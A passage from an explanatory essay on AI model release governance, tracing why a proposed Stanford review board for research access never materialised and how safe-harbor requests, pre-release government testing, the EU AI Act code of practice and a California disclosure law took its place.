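That is well below 65%, so a voluntary board could do some good. But the developers most likely to stay out are probably those that already believe in publishing everything, since they have the least reason to submit to review, and nobody can reverse their releases. Once one group publishes a model, the board's careful decisions about similar models protect very little.

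Closed developers also had little reason to join. Liang and colleagues offered them advice, help from outside researchers and a way to share responsibility. In exchange, the wider community would know when a company went against the board's advice, and the company might face requests for weights or data that it regarded as trade secrets. The plan best suited a company like Meta, which was already willing to share a model with selected researchers. The two groups were in contact. Zhang and colleagues thank Liang and Bommasani for discussing responsible release, and the Stanford post thanks Susan Zhang.

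The board also lacked sanctions against researchers. The five steps end when the developer hands over the model, and nobody is assigned to check whether the researcher keeps to the proposal. The developer could check this if it provided access through an API, but not if it handed over the weights, and a leak of the weights by one approved researcher would undo the board's other decisions. Liang and colleagues partly anticipated this problem by suggesting that developers could host the weights on their own machines.

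Review may also discourage honesty about risks. Partnership on AI had warned that researchers would play down harms if their work were judged only by the harms they admitted to. The Stanford reviewers would judge how well applicants dealt with risks, which rewards frankness, but applicants might still leave out a frightening possibility for fear of being turned down.

The board's remit also would not have covered some of the most visible misuse. The maker of GPT-4chan started from a model that anyone could download, so he never needed research access, and Liang and Rob Reich could condemn the project only afterwards, in their open letter.

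### What took the board's place

There is no sign that anyone set up the review board. In July 2022 Meta was still screening applicants itself and said it was working with the Partnership on AI on industry-wide norms for release. In early 2023 Solaiman wrote that the field had "no standards body or default convener" for such discussions. She credited the Stanford proposal and the Partnership's project with making room for debate, but did not mention a review board.

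Demand for gated weights probably also fell. After Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, most people could download a model better than OPT-175B by accepting its terms, so researchers no longer needed a committee's approval to get one. They still could not download the strongest closed models, and the later arrangements mainly concerned those.

In October 2023 the Partnership on AI published its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, with advice that depends on how capable a model is and how its developer plans to release it. For the most advanced models, it recommends starting with staged releases and restricted access, and considering open weights once developers have shown they can manage the risks. The guidance addresses some of the Stanford researchers' questions, but each developer still applies it to itself.

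In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues, including Liang and Bommasani, asked companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety testing. Companies' terms of service banned many of the tests these researchers wanted to run. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could let universities or nonprofits decide who qualified, to keep abusers from posing as researchers. OpenAI widened its legal protection for researchers after seeing an early draft, though Longpre and colleagues still found its scope unclear.

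This demand is more modest than the Stanford plan's and easier for companies to accept, since researchers would keep using the same interface as paying customers. It would help researchers who want to test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but not those who need the weights or the training data.

Developers have meanwhile given a few outside organisations more access than the public gets. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the nonprofit Alignment Research Center test the model for dangerous abilities. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a US government institute access to major new models before and after release, and a British institute has done similar testing. These evaluators usually look for serious threats, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also negotiate their terms with the developer, so an ordinary academic cannot apply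 for access as the Stanford researchers had imagined.

Laws now require some of what the board could only have recommended. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and reduce the risks, and the European Commission can fine those that do not. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which Meta declined to sign, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign agree to use independent outside evaluators in most cases, publish criteria for choosing some of them, give those evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models, and not retaliate against good-faith testing. In California, a law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators when assessing a new model for catastrophic risks, but does not require them to use any.

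The code's published criteria and open applications come closest to the Stanford plan, but the developer chooses the evaluators, without a board. These provisions cover only systemic risks from the most powerful models, so the student who wanted to study memorisation would probably not qualify. She would do better to use EleutherAI's Pythia models, because she could search their training text without permission.
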